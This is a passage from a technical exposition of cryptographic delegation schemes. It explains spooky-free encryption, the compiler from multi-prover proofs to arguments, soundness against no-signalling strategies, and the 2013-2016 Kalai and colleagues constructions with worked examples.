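One can also keep the original proof and demand more from the encryption. Dodis and colleagues call a scheme spooky-free if separated parties, each seeing only one message, could reproduce any effect that an efficient adversary has on the encrypted messages. The definition compares a real experiment with a simulated one. In the real experiment, someone draws messages m₁, …, mₙ and encrypts each under its own key. The adversary sees all the public keys and ciphertexts and returns n new ciphertexts, which decrypt to m₁′, …, mₙ′. In the simulated experiment, a simulator produces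 each mᵢ′ from only mᵢ and a random string shared by all positions. The scheme is spooky-free if every efficient adversary has an efficient simulator such that no efficient test, given all the original and new messages, can tell the two experiments apart.

This definition supplies what was missing from the earlier soundness argument, which covered only one answer at a time. It applies to a cheating prover in the compiled protocol, with the prover as the adversary and the verifier's questions as the messages. The simulator then answers each question using only that question and shared randomness, as separated provers can. The soundness of the original proof limits how often the verifier accepts such answers. The verifier's decision is an efficient test, so it accepts the real prover's answers almost as often as the simulated ones. With spooky-free homomorphic encryption, the compiler therefore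 works for every one-round multi-prover proof and adds at most a negligible amount to the soundness error.

Spooky-freeness implies semantic security when there are at least two messages. If an adversary could guess something about m₁ from its ciphertext, it could encrypt the guess under the second key. The simulator would then have to produce the same guess as m₂′ without having seen m₁.

### Why non-malleable encryption doesn't help

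Spooky-free encryption is easy to get if it doesn't have to be homomorphic, because every non-malleable scheme is spooky-free. Encryption is non-malleable if nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one that encrypts a related message. In a sealed auction, for instance, a bidder could not turn a rival's encrypted bid into an encryption of that bid plus one dollar. The definition modifies the guessing game for semantic security. After receiving the challenge ciphertext, the attacker may submit one different ciphertext and learn its decryption, but must still be unable to guess which message the challenge contains.

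That single decryption lets an attacker examine all the answers together. Suppose an attacker uses a cheating prover to play the game and has the challenger encrypt the second question. The attacker makes all the other keys itself, so it can decrypt the answers under those keys. Under ordinary semantic security it could not decrypt the second answer, but here it can submit that answer for decryption and test whether it has the right relation to the rest. If the prover returned the challenge ciphertext unchanged, the attacker may not submit it, but in that case the answer is the question itself.

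Dodis and colleagues use this argument to replace the encrypted questions with encryptions of 0, one at a time, without noticeably changing the joint answers. After the last replacement, nothing the prover sees depends on the questions. Each answer is then either a message the prover chose independently of the questions or a copy of the question at the same position. Separated provers with shared randomness can produce both kinds of answer.

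Any semantically secure scheme can be used to build a non-malleable one of this kind, so the necessary assumption is mild. But the honest prover in the compiler must turn an encrypted question into an encrypted answer to that question, which a non-malleable scheme prevents. Like a cheating prover, the honest prover could only return the question or send an answer that doesn't depend on it.

### A homomorphic version that assumes its own conclusion

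The compiler needs encryption that allows computation on each ciphertext separately and no other manipulation. Dodis and colleagues constructed such a scheme by attaching proofs to ciphertexts. A fresh ciphertext comes with a proof that it is a valid encryption of a message its maker knows, and the proof reveals nothing else about the message. Anyone who evaluates a function on the ciphertext must attach a short proof that the result comes from applying some function to a valid fresh ciphertext under the same key. Decryption rejects any ciphertext without a valid proof.

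A spooky combination of two ciphertexts would have no such proof, because the new ciphertext under the first key would depend on the ciphertext under the second in a way that no function of the first ciphertext alone can reproduce. The security proof makes this precise by extracting the functions that the cheating prover applied. A simulator can then apply each function to the message at its own position.

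The short proof of correct evaluation has to be a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge (SNARK), a short, single-message proof that lets one extract a full solution to the problem from its maker. But someone who has a SNARK for NP can use it to prove the original statement directly, without a multi-prover proof, a compiler or encrypted questions. Dodis and colleagues therefore present the scheme as a proof of concept and say that it is of no interest for building succinct arguments. It does show that spooky-freeness and homomorphic evaluation are compatible.

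SNARKs also rest on unusually strong assumptions. LWE is falsifiable, meaning a challenger can set a problem to anyone who claims to have broken it and efficiently check the answer. SNARKs typically require knowledge assumptions, which state that anyone who can produce a certain kind of output must also know some underlying value. No comparable test could refute such an assumption. Dodis and colleagues left open whether more standard assumptions would suffice for spooky-free homomorphic encryption.

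### Short messages and standard assumptions

*Succinct Spooky Free Compilers Are Not Black Box Sound* (Brakerski, Kalai and Perlman, 2017) identifies a serious obstacle to proving this kind of encoding secure. It covers any method of encoding questions that lets the honest provers' programs run on the encoded questions and prevents spooky strategies, including methods designed for one particular multi-prover proof. If the messages are short enough to give an argument for NP with communication n^α, where n is the length of the statement and α is any constant below 1, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove the method secure. Such a reduction turns a successful cheater into an algorithm for breaking the assumption by running the cheater without inspecting its code. The result depends on a plausible assumption that some NP problems are very hard.

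The proof uses a hypothetical cheater with unlimited computing power, who picks false statements that look just like true ones and finds short answers that the verifier accepts. A reduction would have to use this cheater to break the assumption. But an efficient algorithm can imitate the cheater by picking true statements with known solutions and answering honestly. Because the answers are so short, the reduction cannot distinguish the imitation from the real cheater, so it would break the assumption with the imitation too. Together, the reduction and the imitation would form an efficient attack, which the assumption rules out.

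The problem becomes easy if the messages may be long, and Brakerski and colleagues built spooky-free homomorphic encryption for this case from any fully homomorphic scheme. For a one-bit question, the verifier generates two key pairs and encrypts the bit under both. It keeps one secret key at random and discards the other. The honest prover runs its program on both ciphertexts, so the verifier gets the right answer whichever key it kept.

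To see why the prover cannot correlate its answers, suppose the verifier encrypts a random bit under one key and the opposite bit under the other. The prover cannot detect the change, because one secret key is gone and the verifier has the other. The pair of ciphertexts now contains both possible questions. Which one is the real question depends only on which key the verifier kept, and the prover's messages cannot depend on that choice. We can therefore run the prover first and choose the questions afterwards, separately for each position. The answer at each position is then a function of its own question and of randomness common to all positions, so the strategy is local.

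For longer questions, this method needs about one ciphertext per possible question. In a colouring test on a graph with a million vertices, each encrypted question would take about a million ciphertexts. The whole colouring takes only two million bits, so the prover could send that instead.

The impossibility result does not cover security proofs that inspect the cheater's code, or arguments for NP that do not work by preventing spooky strategies. Still, nobody seems to have built a spooky-free homomorphic scheme with short ciphertexts from a standard assumption since then. The nearest recent work is *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (Yang, Yu and Susilo, 2026), which constructs homomorphic encryption that remains secure even if the attacker can have some ciphertexts decrypted. Earlier schemes of this kind needed general SNARKs, knowledge assumptions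 or a random oracle. The new one relies only on LWE and the usual further assumption that publishing an encryption of a scheme's own secret key is safe. It replaces the general SNARK with a short argument designed only to prove that a ciphertext is valid.

This is not spooky-free encryption, and the paper does not present it that way. In the strongest security notion that Yang and colleagues achieve, an attacker who asks for a decryption after receiving the challenge must list the ciphertexts from which the submitted one was computed, and the challenger refuses if the list includes the challenge. A cheating prover in the compiled protocol computes its answers from the challenge ciphertexts, so the argument that works for non-malleable encryption does not apply.

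## The repair: require soundness against every no-signalling strategy

Using spooky-free encryption leaves the multi-prover proof unchanged but requires stronger encryption. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum had already tried the opposite in *Delegation for Bounded Space* (2013), where they kept ordinary homomorphic encryption and strengthened the proof. Because semantic security rules out only signalling, they started from a multi-prover proof that is sound against every no-signalling strategy. Even if the encryption allows spooky strategies, they don't help the prover cheat.

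This splits the problem in two. The cryptographic part is a fairly short reduction that works for any proof with the required property. The other part is to find such a proof, which involves no cryptography. Many familiar proofs, including the colouring test, lack the property. Complexity theorists had already studied the question because entangled provers are a special case of no-signalling provers.

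According to Kalai and colleagues, the manuscript on spooky interactions had implicitly considered and abandoned the same idea. Its goal was short arguments for NP, and under reasonable assumptions no proof for all of NP has this kind of soundness. Kalai and colleagues settled for deterministic computations, which do have suitable proofs. That is still enough for a client who wants to check the output of a long program.

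### The definition for k provers

Let q = (q₁, …, qₖ) be a list of questions, one for each prover. A strategy assigns to each q a probability distribution A(q) over lists of answers (a₁, …, aₖ). For a set S of provers, let q_S be the questions they receive and a_S the answers they give. The strategy is no-signalling if, for every set S and every two lists q and q′ with q_S = q′_S, the answers a_S have the same distribution under A(q) as under A(q′).

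The condition has to cover groups of provers, not just single provers. Suppose there are three provers and each question is one bit. The first prover answers with a random bit r and the second with r XOR q₃. Each answer alone is uniformly random, but the XOR of the two is q₃. The strategy therefore satisfies the condition for every single prover but violates it for S = {1, 2}.

A real encryption scheme can leak a tiny amount of information, so the soundness proof needs a version of the definition with some tolerance. Kalai sets out three versions, which differ in how close the two distributions of a_S must be:

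- Exact: the distributions are identical.
- Statistical: their statistical distance is at most some small number δ. This distance is ½ Σᵥ |Pr[a_S = v] − Pr[a′_S = v]|, where a′_S stands for the answers under A(q′). It equals the largest difference in acceptance probability that any test can achieve, however long the test takes to run.
- Computational: no efficient test can tell the distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

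A proof has soundness error ε against one of these classes if, for every false statement and every strategy in the class, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε. A larger δ allows more strategies, so soundness is harder to achieve.

The computational version allows far more than the statistical one. In the compiled protocol, a cheating prover could take the second ciphertext and the second public key, encrypt both under the first key, and return the result as its first answer. The verifier decrypts this answer and finds an encryption of q₂. No efficient test reveals anything about q₂, so this behaviour is computationally no-signalling. But someone with unlimited time could break the inner encryption and read q₂, so the statistical distance is close to 1. This cheat is possible whenever the proof's answers are long enough to contain a key and a ciphertext.

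### The soundness reduction

Suppose that a multi-prover proof has soundness error ε against all strategies that are no-signalling up to a statistical distance of δ. In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai and colleagues prove that the BMW compiler turns it into an argument with the same soundness error ε if the encryption is strong enough. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that an efficient prover P* gets the verifier to accept a false statement x with probability greater than ε.

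P* yields a strategy for the original multi-prover proof. For each list of questions q, define A(q) as the distribution of the answers that this procedure gives:

1. Generate k fresh pairs of keys.
2. Encrypt each qᵢ under the i-th public key.
3. Run P* on the public keys and ciphertexts.
4. Decrypt each reply with the matching secret key.

If the original proof's verifier draws the questions, this procedure reproduces exactly what happens in the compiled protocol, so the verifier accepts x with the same probability, which is greater than ε. Separated provers could not carry out the procedure, but a no-signalling strategy does not require that they can.

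It remains to show that the strategy is no-signalling up to δ. Suppose it is not. Then there are a set S, two lists q and q′ that agree on S, and a test D that outputs 1 with noticeably different probabilities on a_S in the two cases, the difference being more than δ. The earlier reduction for two questions extends to this case, and an attacker can break the encryption as follows:

1. It gives the challenger two lists of messages, the questions in q outside S and the questions in q′ outside S. The challenger picks one of the lists, encrypts each message under a fresh key, and sends the public keys and ciphertexts.
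2. The attacker generates the keys for the positions in S itself and encrypts the questions q_S, which are the same in both lists.
3. It puts all the keys and ciphertexts in order and runs P* on them.
4. It decrypts the replies at the positions in S and discards the others, which it cannot read.
5. It runs D on the decrypted answers and outputs the result.

The decrypted answers are distributed exactly as a_S under A(q) if the challenger encrypted the questions from q, and as a_S under A(q′) if it encrypted those from q′. The attacker's output distribution therefore differs between the two cases by more than δ.

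For the example with three provers, the attack looks like this:

| Position | Who makes the keys | Encrypted question | What the attacker does with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | q₁ | Decrypts it and gets r |
| 2 | Attacker | q₂ | Decrypts it and gets r XOR q₃ |
| 3 | Challenger | 0 or 1 | Discards it |

The XOR of the two decrypted bits is q₃, so the attacker always knows which message the challenger encrypted. No efficient prover can behave like this if the encryption is secure.

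In the guessing game that defines semantic security, the challenger encrypts only one message, while here it may encrypt up to k. Changing the questions outside S from q to q′ one at a time closes this gap. Together, these at most k changes shift the output of D by more than δ, so at least one of them must shift it by more than δ/k. Only one ciphertext differs at that step, so the attacker can use the challenger's ciphertext there and generate all the other keys itself. For example, with ten questions outside S and a total shift of 0.1, some step shifts the output by at least 0.01, which lets the attacker guess which message was encrypted with probability at least 0.505. An encryption scheme that limits the shift for a single ciphertext to δ/k therefore rules out the attack.

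The attacker needs x, S, the two lists, the test and the right step. The proof shows that these exist but not how to find them, so the attacking program has them built in. The encryption must therefore resist attackers with fixed advice for each key length, a common requirement in cryptography.

So the strategy is no-signalling up to δ and makes the verifier accept a false statement with probability greater than ε. This contradicts the soundness of the original proof, so P* cannot exist.

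A prover that implements a PR box still passes every test in the reduction, but here the proof's own soundness deals with it.

### Why the first theorems needed stronger encryption

The attacker is only as fast as the test D, and the statistical definition allows any test, however slow. The only guarantee is that D reads at most m bits, where m is the total length of the k answers. Any yes-or-no test on m bits can be written as a table with 2ᵐ entries, so the attacker may need time about 2ᵐ. The encryption must then withstand attacks that take this long, not just polynomial-time attacks.

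In the 2014 proof, m is polylogarithmic in the running time of the computation. Suppose m = (log n)² for an input of n bits. For an input of about a million bits, log n is 20 and 2ᵐ is 2⁴⁰⁰, or n²⁰. For an input of about a trillion bits, log n is 40 and 2ᵐ is n⁴⁰. The exponent grows with n, so no polynomial bounds the attacker's time. Cryptographers call such a running time quasi-polynomial.

The tolerance δ is also very small, about 2^(−polylog(n)) in the 2014 proof, so the encryption must keep the attacker's advantage at least that small. The usual security definition only requires the advantage to be smaller than one over every polynomial.

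Longer keys allow a weaker security assumption but make the messages longer. If the keys have length nᵅ for some constant α > 0, an attack that takes quasi-polynomial time in n also takes quasi-polynomial time in the key length, so the encryption only has to resist quasi-polynomial-time attacks. If the key length is only polylogarithmic in n, the same attack may take time 2 to the power of some root of the key length, so the encryption must have sub-exponential security, which is a stronger assumption.

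This also explains the cheat in which the first answer contains an encryption of the second question. If breaking the encryption takes much longer than 2ᵐ steps, an m-bit answer cannot give even an observer with unlimited time usable information about another question, because a table with 2ᵐ entries could extract that information and so break the encryption too quickly.

The proof in the 2013 paper used a number of provers roughly proportional to the memory s of the computation, so the total length of the answers grew with s. The keys had to be longer than that total, and the verifier's running time was polynomial in s. In 2014, Kalai and colleagues reduced the number of provers to polylog(t) for a computation of t steps, which removed the dependence on memory.

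### Computational no-signalling and ordinary encryption

Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai (2016), in *Non-Interactive RAM and Batch NP Delegation from any PIR*, avoided the slow test by requiring the proof to be sound against strategies that are only computationally no-signalling. If the strategy built from P* violates this condition, by definition an efficient test detects the violation. This makes the attacker in the reduction efficient too, so ordinary semantic security against polynomial-time attackers is enough.

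The difficulty now lies in the proof, which must withstand more kinds of cheating, including answers that contain encryptions of other questions. Brakerski and colleagues used the same proof as the earlier papers but gave a new analysis of its soundness. Whenever their analysis relies on an event having the same probability under two sets of questions, an efficient test must be able to recognise that event from the answers.

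They also considered only efficient provers. That is enough for the compiler, because the strategy in the reduction generates keys, encrypts, runs P* and decrypts, all of which are efficient. But their soundness theorem doesn't strictly contain the 2014 one, which covers provers with unlimited computing power whose answers satisfy the statistical condition.

The encryption can be any PIR scheme with short messages that is secure against polynomial-time attackers. Such schemes exist under standard lattice assumptions, for example.

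### Letting the prover choose the statement

The verifier's message in the compiled protocol hardly depends on the statement. In the 2014 version, the verifier can prepare it knowing only an upper bound on the computation's running time. A client would therefore like to publish the encrypted questions once, as a public key, and let servers later prove statements about any computation with a single message each. But the earlier theorems assume that the statement is fixed before the prover sees the encrypted questions, and a cheating server could read the public key before choosing which false statement to prove.

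The problem is in the soundness proof. The earlier analysis runs the cheating prover many times on different questions about the same statement, and pieces together the computation that the prover claims took place. A prover that picks a new statement on each run never gives enough answers about any one statement for this to work.

Brakerski and colleagues reject guessing the statement beforehand because it requires very long messages and a very strong assumption about the encryption. A guess at an n-bit input is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the soundness error would have to be far below 2⁻ⁿ for the argument to work. The client would also have to fix a maximum input length in advance.

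Instead, they make the statement part of the no-signalling condition. Kalai describes this as adding a dummy question q₀, which is always the same, and treating the prover's chosen statement x as the answer to it. For any set S, the joint distribution of x and a_S must then not depend on the questions outside S. In particular, the distribution of x alone must not depend on any of the questions. A prover may still choose its answers to suit x, or x to suit its answers, but it may not use the hidden questions to pick a false statement whose errors they miss. A proof is adaptively sound if provers who satisfy this condition almost never get a false statement of their choice accepted.

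The reduction needs almost no change. The prover sends x unencrypted, so the attacker can read it and give it to the test along with the decrypted answers.

To achieve adaptive soundness, Brakerski and colleagues had to handle provers that keep changing the statement, so they defined soundness in terms of contradictions. Their scheme handles programs that read and write a large database. The client keeps only a short digest of the database, the root of a hash tree like the one in Kilian's argument. Soundness means that no efficient prover can find a program, a digest and two different outcomes such that the client accepts a proof for each outcome. If the client computed the digest honestly, the true outcome has an acceptable proof, so the prover cannot find one for a false outcome.

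A prover that violates this claims two computations of T steps that start in the same state and end differently. Let pᵢ be the probability, over runs of the prover, that the two computations agree after step i. Then p₀ = 1 and p_T = 0, so for some i the probability falls by at least 1/T between step i and step i + 1. By the no-signalling condition, pᵢ is nearly the same whatever other steps one asks about. So if one asks about steps i and i + 1 in the same run, the computations agree at the earlier step and disagree at the later one with probability at least about 1/T.

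For a million steps, this happens in about one run in a million, which is often enough for an efficient attack. The statement may differ between runs, but the step i stays the same. The analysis also shows that the prover's answers almost always follow the program's rules from one step to the next. So when the computations separate, one step of the program has led from a single state to two different states. Because the state contains only a digest of the database, this can happen only if the answers reveal two inputs with the same hash. The prover would therefore give an efficient way to break the hash function.

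This argument requires T to be polynomial in the security parameter λ, because otherwise the attack would take too long. For longer computations, up to 2^λ steps, Brakerski and colleagues again need a stronger assumption.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the table below, n is the input length. The first row covers any computation that takes t steps and uses s units of memory, the next two cover any problem solvable in polynomial time, and the last covers a program of length |M| that takes T steps. The times in the first three rows leave out polylogarithmic factors.

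| Version | Verifier's time | Prover's time | Communication | Attacks the encryption must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | n + poly(s) | poly(t) | poly(s) | Sub-exponential |
| 2014, long keys | n | poly(n) | nᵅ for any α > 0 | Quasi-polynomial |
| 2014, short keys | n | poly(n) | polylog(n) | Sub-exponential |
| 2016 | \|M\| · poly(λ), given a digest | poly(T, λ) | poly(λ) | Polynomial |

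In the 2016 version, computing the digest takes time proportional to the database's size times a polynomial in λ. The client does this once and can then check many computations on the same data. If a program changes the database, the server also sends a new digest and proves that it is correct.

All these results hold with PIR in place of homomorphic encryption. In the 2014 version, the questions have polylogarithmic length, so a straightforward table of answers would have quasi-polynomial size. But Kalai and colleagues observe that each answer depends on only about log n bits of the question, so a table of polynomial size is enough.

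### Only the holder of the keys can check a proof

In all these versions, as in the original compiler, only the verifier who sent the questions can check the proof. Publishing the keys would not help, because anyone who has them can read the questions, so the soundness theorem would no longer apply to later proofs. A company that rents a server can check the server's result, but it can't use the proof to convince a regulator or a customer.

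Adaptive soundness lets a client use the same public key for many proofs, but only if dishonest servers don't learn whether the client accepted their proofs. Suppose a server tries to learn the first bit of q₁. It takes a true statement and prepares all its answers honestly except the first. For the first answer, it homomorphically evaluates a modified program that gives the right answer if the first bit of q₁ is 0 and a meaningless string if the bit is 1. The server can't tell which it has sent. But if the client checks this answer, it accepts the proof only when the bit is 0, so its decision reveals the bit.

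The server can repeat this for every bit of every question. With 100 questions of 20 bits each, 2,000 proofs are enough. Once the server knows all the questions, it can choose its answers together to fit a false statement, and no-signalling soundness does not cover provers who can do that.

The reduction fails for the same reason. To run a prover that must be told whether its earlier proofs were accepted, the attacker would have to compute the verifier's decision, which can depend on all the answers, including those only the challenger can decrypt.

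A few leaked decisions do little harm. A prover that sees none of the decisions could guess r of them correctly with probability at least 2⁻ʳ, so learning them multiplies its chance of cheating by at most 2ʳ. For ten decisions that factor is about 1,000, which is harmless if the original chance was negligible. But the bound quickly becomes useless as r grows, and the attack above shows that many decisions can reveal everything. The client must therefore keep its decisions secret or generate new keys when they leak. Secrecy may be difficult, since a server can often tell that a client has rejected its work, for instance when the client doesn't pay or requests the computation again.

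Other proofs that depend on a secret verification key have the same weakness. *Reusable designated verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (2022), which concerns proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, distinguishes one-time from reusable soundness for this reason. According to Brakerski and colleagues, no delegation scheme known in 2016 from standard assumptions was secure against provers who could observe the verifier's decisions. Cryptographers have since developed schemes in which anyone can check the proof, so the decision reveals nothing the prover could not work out itself.

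## Building a proof that no-signalling provers cannot cheat

The soundness theorem for the BMW compiler is useful only if there is a multi-prover proof in which no-signalling provers cannot cheat. In 2014, Kalai and colleagues constructed one for every deterministic computation. Its questions and checks resemble those of older proofs, but the usual soundness argument fails against no-signalling provers, so most of their effort went into a new analysis. Rothblum (2015) gives the full construction and analysis in *Verifiable Outsourcing of Computation*.

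### No fixed string of answers

To prove soundness against separated provers, one usually fixes each prover's best answer to every question. These answers form a long string, and one then shows that every such string fails some of the verifier's checks if the statement is false.

No-signalling provers need not have such a string. For example, in the two-colouring test on a ring of three points, they always pass by answering with a random colour and its opposite whenever the verifier asks about two different points. No single colouring of the three points could produce all these answers.

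This cheat fails if the verifier can ask about all three points at once. At least two of the three answers would then match, so some pair of points must get matching answers with probability at least 1/3. By the no-signalling condition, the answers for that pair must match just as often when the verifier asks about it alone. The more questions the provers must be ready to answer together, the fewer ways they have to cheat, so the construction includes more provers than the verifier's checks require. As Kalai and colleagues explained in 2013, the extra provers receive dummy questions, and the verifier ignores their answers.

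Each extra prover adds a ciphertext to the compiled protocol, so it helps to use few of them. The 2014 construction uses a number of provers polylogarithmic in the running time.

### The computation as a polynomial

A program that takes t steps and uses s units of memory can be rewritten as a circuit of logic gates, with about t layers of about s gates each. Let N be the total number of wires, roughly t times s. An honest prover runs the program, so it knows the bit on every wire.

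The prover next encodes these bits so that an error in one of them affects almost the whole encoding. Suppose there are 65,536 wires, or 2¹⁶. Each wire gets a label of four numbers between 0 and 15, which makes it a point in a four-dimensional grid. Over a finite field, such as the integers modulo 1,009, exactly one polynomial X in four variables, with degree at most 15 in each, equals the correct bit at every grid point. The prover evaluates X at all points over the field, including those outside the grid. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 60 in every 1,009 points, or about 6%, so changing a single wire's bit changes at least 94% of the values.

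The conditions for a correct computation can all be written as clauses about three wires, of the form "wire i₁ has the value b₁, or wire i₂ has b₂, or wire i₃ has b₃". Let φ be 1 if a clause is among the conditions and 0 otherwise, and extend φ to a polynomial in the same way. Now define

P₀(i₁, i₂, i₃, b₁, b₂, b₃) = φ(i₁, i₂, i₃, b₁, b₂, b₃) · (X(i₁) − b₁) · (X(i₂) − b₂) · (X(i₃) − b₃)

The product is 0 if the clause is not required or at least one of its three parts is true. So P₀ is 0 on the whole grid exactly when the computation is correct and ends in acceptance.

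The verifier cannot inspect the whole grid. The provers therefore also answer questions about further polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which combines the values of the previous one along one coordinate:

Pᵢ(z) = Σₕ Pᵢ₋₁(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, h, zᵢ₊₁, …, z_ℓ) · zᵢʰ

Here h runs over the possible digits, and ℓ is the number of coordinates (15 in the example). If P₀ is 0 on the grid, the last polynomial is 0 everywhere.

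The verifier makes three kinds of checks:

- The values of each polynomial along a random line must form a polynomial of low degree in one variable.
- Each Pᵢ must match Pᵢ₋₁ along a random line parallel to the i-th axis.
- P₀ must match the formula above at a random point.

The verifier repeats each check k times and sends every question to a different prover, chosen at random. The random assignment keeps the provers from treating some positions differently from others, so the analysis can assume that the answers depend only on which questions the verifier asks.

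To make the third check, the verifier needs the value of φ, which depends on the whole circuit. Kalai and colleagues split φ into two parts. The verifier computes the part that depends on the input, in nearly linear time. The other part depends only on the circuit, and computing it takes only about log N memory. The provers supply its value with a second, simpler proof that is also sound against no-signalling strategies. The provers' work in that proof is exponential in the memory, and therefore polynomial in N.

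### From occasional to almost certain acceptance

Suppose cheating provers get a false statement accepted once in 1,000 attempts. The analysis first converts their strategy into one that almost always passes a slightly more lenient test.

Suppose we ask for 2k copies of a check and divide them at random into two halves. If 20 or more copies fail, the probability that all the failures land in the second half is below 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. So the first half almost never passes completely while the second half contains 20 or more failures. The first half passes in one run in 1,000, and among those runs the second half contains 20 or more failures at most about once in 1,000.

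Discarding the other runs leaves the strategy nearly no-signalling, because the decision to keep a run depends only on the answers to the first half, and the joint distribution of those answers and any further group of answers does not depend on the remaining questions.

The provers may still give a few wrong answers, so the analysis reads a wire by drawing many random lines through its grid point, rather than asking for X at that point directly. It asks for the values of X elsewhere on each line and computes from them what the value at the point should be. Almost always, most lines give the same result, which counts as the value of the wire. This value can change from run to run and with the choice of lines, so there is still no fixed string. But if the analysis reads a gate's two inputs and its output together, the three values fit the gate except with very small probability, for instance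 1/t³.

These wire readings are thought experiments that the real verifier never carries out. They are possible because the no-signalling condition covers every set of questions the verifier could have asked.

### Climbing a circuit of three gates

Consider a circuit with input bits x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1, and three gates:

- u = x₁ AND x₂
- v = x₃ AND x₄
- y = u OR v

The correct output is y = 0, but the provers claim it is 1. Suppose each of the eight conditions (four for the inputs, three for the gates and one for the claimed output) fails with probability at most 1/1,000.

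| Wires read together | Gate condition | Bound on the probability of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, u | u = x₁ AND x₂ | 3/1,000 for u |
| x₃, x₄, v | v = x₃ AND x₄ | 3/1,000 for v |
| u, v, y | y = u OR v | 7/1,000 for y |

In the first row, u can be wrong only if x₁ is wrong, x₂ is wrong or the three values don't fit the gate. The last row adds the bounds for u and v to 1/1,000 for the final gate. So y is 0 in at least 993 of 1,000 runs. But the output condition requires y = 1 in at least 999 of 1,000 runs, which is a contradiction. In fact, the failure probabilities of the eight conditions must add up to at least 1, so at least one fails with probability 1/8 or more.

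The last row depends on the no-signalling condition because it reuses bounds for u and v from runs in which they were asked with other questions. Provers who could signal would satisfy every condition by answering u = 0 when asked about it with x₁ and x₂, and u = 1 when asked about it with y.

### How errors grow with depth

In the table, the bound rises from 1/1,000 for an input to 3/1,000 and then 7/1,000. It roughly doubles with each layer, because a wire can be wrong if either of its two inputs is. After 40 layers it has grown by a factor of about two trillion, and a program that runs for a billion steps has about a billion layers.

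This happens because no single run with no-signalling provers reveals all the gates, so the probability that all of them are right together is undefined. The failure of one gate therefore counts again for every path from that gate to the output. With a fixed string of answers, one could add up the failure probabilities of all the gates and count each gate once, however many later wires depend on it.

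In 2013, Kalai and colleagues avoided the doubling by reading two whole layers at once. If all of one layer is right and every gate between the two is computed correctly, all of the next layer is right too. The probability that a layer contains an error therefore grows by only a small fixed amount per layer. But because it read whole layers, that version needed a number of provers roughly proportional to the memory.

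### Adding an encoding to every layer

The 2014 construction applies the same proof to a larger circuit. After each layer of the original circuit, Kalai and colleagues insert a block of gates that computes a low-degree encoding of that layer, like the polynomial X but for one layer only. The block also checks that the values along every line of the encoding form a low-degree polynomial. The block's size is polynomial in s, but its depth is only proportional to log s.

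A random point of the encoding now tests the whole layer. For any wire in the layer, the values on the line through its grid point and the random point almost always form a low-degree polynomial. If the wire is wrong, this polynomial differs from the correct one, so with the numbers above the two agree on at most about 6% of the line, and the random point is very likely to be wrong too. Therefore, if random points are almost always right, each wire is almost always right too.

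A single random point would miss a wrong wire up to 6% of the time, which is far too often over a billion layers. Kalai and colleagues therefore use several random points and ask whether all of them are right. With 20 points, a wrong wire leaves all of them right with probability below 10⁻²⁴.

The analysis now climbs from one set of test points to the next:

1. Consider only the runs in which the test points of layer i are right. In these runs, each wire of the layer is wrong with probability at most about ε, the probability that a local condition fails.
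2. Each wire of the next layer depends on two of these wires and one gate, so it is wrong with probability at most about 3ε.
3. The block that encodes the next layer has depth proportional to log s. The error may double at each level of the block, but after so few doublings it has grown only by a factor polynomial in s.
4. The test points of layer i + 1 are therefore right in almost all of the runs considered. Keep those runs and repeat the argument.

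The doubling starts again from ε at each layer, and the number of discarded runs grows only linearly with the number of layers. The total error is about t times a polynomial in s times ε. For a billion steps and a block that multiplies the error by a million, the total error is about 10¹⁵ times ε, so an ε of 10⁻¹⁸ reduces it to one in 1,000. ε shrinks exponentially as the verifier repeats its checks, so polylogarithmically many repetitions are enough.

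In the resulting theorem, the client sets the security level by choosing a parameter k above some power of log t. The soundness error is then 2⁻ᵏ. The protocol uses k provers and the verifier takes time n · k² on an n-bit input, both up to polylogarithmic factors in t.

### Why the climb needs a deterministic computation

At every stage, the argument compares a wire with its correct value. In a deterministic computation, the input determines that value. A proof for an NP statement also involves a witness, a solution that the prover knows and the verifier doesn't. In the three-gate circuit, suppose x₁ to x₄ are witness bits and the provers claim that some choice of them gives y = 1. Then u = 1 is right for some witnesses and wrong for others, so "the probability that u is wrong" has no meaning.

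Correctness is hard to define relative to the prover's witness because, as Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation*, the prover may use a different witness every time, and the witness is too long to read in full. If a circuit uses the same witness bit in two distant places, the prover could give it one value in readings near the first place and another in readings near the second. Every local condition might then hold even though no single witness satisfies all of them.

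### The best no-signalling strategy is a linear program

This difficulty is not just a weakness of the analysis. There is a general limit on what any proof of this kind can establish.

A strategy for the CHSH game consists of 16 numbers P(a, b | x, y), one for each combination of questions and answers. They must be non-negative and add up to 1 for each pair of questions. The no-signalling conditions are equations between sums of these numbers, and the winning probability is a weighted sum of the same numbers. Finding the best no-signalling strategy therefore means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size.

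The same holds for any one-round proof. If the verifier runs in polynomial time, the number of unknowns is at most exponential, so an exponential-time algorithm can compute the highest probability of acceptance and so decide whether the statement is true. Kalai reports that Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto used this argument in 2009 to show that such proofs cover only problems in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. They also showed that such proofs exist for all of PSPACE, but with provers that need far more time than the computation itself. The 2014 construction covers all of EXP, so the problems with such proofs are exactly those in EXP.

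No comparable shortcut is known for local strategies. An algorithm can guess the provers' answer tables and check them, which is why ordinary multi-prover proofs reach NEXP.

The number of provers also matters more than it does for ordinary proofs, where two are enough. Ito proved in 2010 that two-prover proofs with no-signalling soundness work only for languages in PSPACE. Holden and Kalai later extended this limit to proofs with up to about √(log n) provers, provided the soundness error is negligible. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, the 2014 construction's large number of provers is therefore at least partly necessary.

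The linear program also makes short no-signalling PCPs for NP unlikely. In the talk *SNARGs for NP & Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, Mathialagan, Devadas and colleagues consider a PCP with ℓ entries, of which the verifier reads k. The linear program has size about ℓ raised to a constant multiple of k. For a satisfiability problem with n = 1,000,000 variables, let ℓ be n³ and k be (log n)², or about 400. Then ℓᵏ is about 2^24,000, while trying every assignment would take 2^1,000,000 steps. A no-signalling PCP of this size for NP would thus give an algorithm for satisfiability much faster than researchers believe possible.

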